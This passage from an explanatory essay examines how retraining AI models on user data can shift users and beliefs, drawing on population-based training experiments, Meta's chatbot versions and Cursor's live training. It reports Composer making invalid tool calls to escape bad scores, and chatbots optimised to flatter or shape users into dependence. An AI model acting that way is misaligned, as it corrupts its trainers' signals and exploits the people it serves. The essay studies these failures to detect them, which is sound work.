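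Paid raters weaken this loop if they aren't heavy users of the product, since their labels don't follow the users' tastes. But the stored histories still change, so if more people ask for reassurance, the next policy is trained more on answering such requests.

Beliefs can drift even without an approval score. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, model a group of people who each take noisy measurements of a quantity and consult a shared language model. The language model learns from their beliefs and reports back a combined estimate. Each person treats this estimate as independent evidence, although it already includes her own belief, so she counts that belief twice. The language model then learns from her inflated confidence.

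With N − 1 people, let λ₁ be the weight that the language model gives to each person's belief and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the language model. A belief that goes out to everyone and comes back has its weight multiplied by

(N − 1) · λ₁ · λ₂

If this value is above 1, the recycled evidence grows faster than new measurements can correct it, and the group almost surely fails to settle on the truth, whereas at 1 or below it succeeds. With 100 people, weights slightly above 0.1 push the value above 1. However, Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to trust each source less as a group grows, so a large user base doesn't guarantee failure.

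They also looked for the loop in WildChat's ChatGPT conversations. The range of concepts in users' messages narrowed suddenly after some GPT releases and stayed narrower, but in other cases it widened over time. New releases also attract new users and new uses, so these data are at most suggestive.

### When short-sighted learners stop being short-sighted

Selection can bring back the incentive that training leaves out. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested this in small simulations. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in its own future inputs, such as when a recommender makes its users easier to predict.

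Krueger and colleagues call an incentive present if a behaviour would improve performance. They call it revealed to a learner if the learner, given enough capacity and experience, would learn that behaviour more often than chance, and hidden otherwise. This definition is looser than the path test's, which considers only the utility that the agent is optimising. Under the looser definition, an incentive to prepare users is present throughout the retraining loop but hidden under ordinary training. They warn that changing the learning algorithm can reveal a hidden incentive even when the reward stays the same.

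The change Krueger and colleagues studied was population-based training, which runs many learners side by side. At regular intervals it replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best-performing 20%, then randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. They built two deliberately simple "unit tests" to see whether this exposes the incentive.

In the prediction test, a learner guesses two random numbers that both average zero, so its best guess for each is zero. But if its guess for one number is above 0.5, the other number becomes perfectly predictable on the next step. Guessing just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now but removes the other number's variance from the error on the next step. A learner passes if it still guesses zero for both.

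The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous action.

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more than cooperating on the current step but lowers the next reward by 1. Constant cooperation averages 0 and constant defection averages −0.5. The agent's discount factor is zero, so it should consider only the current reward and defect. Cooperation counts as failure here because the agent gives up current reward to improve its later situation, as a chat model would if it shaped its users for later reward.

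Learners trained in the ordinary way almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues also tried population-based training, with populations of 10, 100 and 1,000. These learners often failed, especially when the population was large and copying was frequent. A large population is more likely to include a learner that happens to invest in the future, and copying then spreads that behavior.

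For example, in a group of five learners, all are cooperating and earning 0 when one switches to defection. It earns 0.5, so the algorithm replaces another learner with a copy of it. Two steps after the switch, both defectors earn −0.5 because of their own earlier defection, while the three cooperators still earn 0. Copying now favours the cooperators, even though no individual learner ever got credit for a later reward.

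Krueger and colleagues also found failures without selection, using Q-learning, which estimates the average reward for each action. The discount was again zero, but in 10 of 30 runs the agent learned to cooperate most of the time. An agent that usually repeats its last action mostly gets 0 when it cooperates, because it also cooperated the step before, and −0.5 when it defects, because it also defected the step before. This makes cooperating look better than it is. The failures depended on a particular starting memory and starting state, and without these the agent always learned to defect. However, the failures persisted in runs of 50,000 steps.

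A reward model fitted to pooled logs could make the same mistake. For example, a company might pool logs from a warm version and a plain version of an assistant. After months of use, the warm version's users approve of 60% of replies in any style, and the plain version's users approve of 50%. If the text doesn't show which version someone has been using, a new reward model will score warm replies higher, because most of them went to the users who approve more often. The next policy then earns reward for warmth because warmth changed people in the past, even though neither group now prefers warm replies to plain ones. The company could prevent this by randomly varying the style of replies within each group of users.

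### Swapping environments

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping. Learners rotate through separate copies of the environment, so a learner that invests in one copy soon leaves it, and another learner gets the benefit. In both unit tests, this cut the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary training. The main exception was a population of 10 with copying at every step, where cooperation still reached up to 20%. With Q-learning, no run ended up mostly cooperating.

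It didn't work in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news recommender, which Farquhar, Carey and Everitt later used to study drift. Krueger's team ran 20 recommenders in each trial, with copying every 10 steps, and repeated the comparison 20 times. Population-based training made predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests and the mix of users faster. Often only one type of user was left after a few hundred steps.

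Because higher accuracy by itself increases drift, the study also compared systems at equal accuracy. Population-based training caused less change than ordinary training below 60% accuracy and more above it. Apparently only fairly capable recommenders could exploit the incentive.

Context swapping had no significant effect on the extra change that selection caused. Krueger and colleagues think it is poorly suited to the recommender, because the copies of the environment diverge and the best recommendations in one may be wrong in another. A company with a chat assistant would have a similar problem. It could test each version on users who had been talking to a different version, so that no version benefited from habits it had created. But it would then also miss the legitimate benefits of users having learned to use an assistant well.

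### Selecting versions on live users

Chat companies have used user behaviour to select their chatbots' replies for years. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how Chai Research trained a reward model on signs of engagement in its companion app, such as whether users kept writing or asked for a different reply. The reward model picked the draft it scored highest from several, but didn't change the chatbot's weights. In live tests, it lengthened conversations by up to 70% and raised retention by more than 30%. The company planned a "data fly-wheel" that would alternately retrain the chatbot and the reward model on the latest conversations.

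Meta's social characters have gone through such a cycle many times. Nie and colleagues produced 15 versions between January 2024 and April 2025, seven before the public launch and eight after it. For each new version, the team samples recent conversations, has paid raters judge replies, updates the reward models and runs fixed-history training. It then gives promising versions to randomly chosen users for a week. Each version starts again from Llama 3.1, so behavior carries over from one version to the next mainly through the data.

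Seven of the eight versions released after launch increased engagement. The exception was version 12, which over-optimised its reward model. The largest gains were 8.8% in engagement breadth (the average share of days on which people used the characters) and 19.4% in engagement depth.

A version that makes people want to come back the next day gets no reward for it in single-reply training, but it does better in a week-long live test. The team also used live tests to choose its training methods, which affect every later version. For example, it switched to GRPO from another training algorithm after a 1.52% gain in breadth. OpenAI made the same kind of selection when it released its sycophantic GPT-4o update after good A/B results.

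Meta's selection among model versions was much weaker than population-based training in the unit tests, which exposed the incentive only with large populations and frequent copying. Meta released about one version a month and compared only a few candidates. But people made the choices, and people can work out why a version did well and deliberately strengthen that feature in the next.

Meta also trained two versions of the same starting model, one on conversations with the latest release and the other on conversations with earlier releases. The version trained on recent conversations achieved 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth. Nie and colleagues attribute this to training on situations that the current model produces. Training on recent conversations would also fit the policy to any habits that users had recently acquired, and the comparison can't separate the two effects.

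The reward models quickly became less accurate on new data. One trained on data up to September 2024 matched raters' choices on 72.5% of comparisons from its latest batch of stored conversations, but on only 56–58% from the next three batches. On conversations that raters held themselves, its accuracy fell from 61% to about 50%, which is chance. These drops probably came from changes in the conversations and replies rather than in people's preferences. The model trained on all the data up to December scored 74.2% on both the September and December batches of stored conversations, which would be unlikely if raters had reversed their opinions of the same kinds of reply. The labels also came from paid raters, so they are weak evidence of users' tastes.

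### Did users change, or did the product improve?

We can't answer this from Meta's engagement gains. Suppose people normally use the characters on 30% of days, and a 4% gain in breadth takes the average to 31.2%. The same average could mean that everyone enjoys the product slightly more, or that one user in fifty has developed a habit and now returns on 90% of days while nobody else has changed.

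Depth is harder still to interpret because it leaves out people who don't use the characters at all. If 50 users spend ten minutes each and another 50 spend two, the average is six minutes. If 20 of the light users then leave, the average rises to seven, a gain of 17%, although nobody is spending longer. At Meta, breadth usually rose along with depth, so the loss of light users probably doesn't explain the whole gain, but it could explain part of it.

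Some gains clearly came from new features. Letting users request images added 1.7% to breadth. Letting the characters also offer images unprompted, together with other improvements, added another 2.1%. Nie and colleagues say that new models did not account for all of the growth in engagement over the period.

The share of replies with a positive tone rose from about 45% to 60% over the 15 versions. Emoji use jumped in versions 11 and 12, and the team brought it down by changing its guidelines and data. Nie and colleagues take such recoveries as evidence that the process corrects itself. It can correct faults that somebody measures, but their quality measures describe the replies, not the users. Growing dependence among users would appear in their figures only as engagement, which the team was trying to increase.

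A better test would keep a random group of users on an old version for several months, then move everyone to the same model. If the two groups still behaved differently after the move, the versions would have changed the users themselves. Surveys of mood, beliefs and reliance at the same time would show whether people wanted the change.

### Faster loops on live traffic

Cursor's training loop for its programming model takes about five hours, and users usually react to an edit within an hour. Jackson and colleagues report that in a live test of Composer 1.5, edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. An edit can get credit for any effect on the user that appears in the feedback collected for that edit, but not for effects on later rounds of training.

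Cursor's model Composer found a way to influence which examples it learned from. Cursor discarded examples that contained invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to make an invalid call when it was likely to fail at a task, which let it avoid a bad score. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes such tricks easier to catch, since real users notice when their work isn't getting done. That seems right for code that doesn't run, but users who have come to depend on flattery have no reason to complain about it.

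They expect feedback to arrive less often as models take on longer tasks and users judge a whole outcome at once. This could strengthen the incentive to shape users, because each reward would cover more of the model's effect on a person. They are also exploring versions for particular organisations, which could strengthen the incentive too, because each version would learn from a smaller, more familiar group.

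Retraining doesn't always make drift accumulate. *CoRe* (2026) describes a system that rewrites video-search queries and learns from fresh data every week. Three times, the new version's behaviour shifted while its reward stayed flat. The next week's retraining did not reproduce the shift in any of these cases, so the shifts look like noise in one week's data. However, the reward came from a model of search relevance, so changing users would have raised it less than it would raise a reward based on approval.

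*G-CAST* (2026), a system for shopping agents, allows a change to the reward only if it targets a specific scoring error and passes validation before training. This could stop a faulty update, but if the people who supply the validation data have changed in the same way as those who supply the training data, a faulty reward will still look accurate.

Comparing each version only with the one before can also miss slow drift. *CoRe* found weekly changes in its stability measures close to zero. But if a habit became 0.5% more common each week, the change would be hard to distinguish from zero in any single comparison, and after a year the habit would be 30% more common. To detect this, a developer would have to keep an early version and compare new versions with it, on users who had never talked to either.
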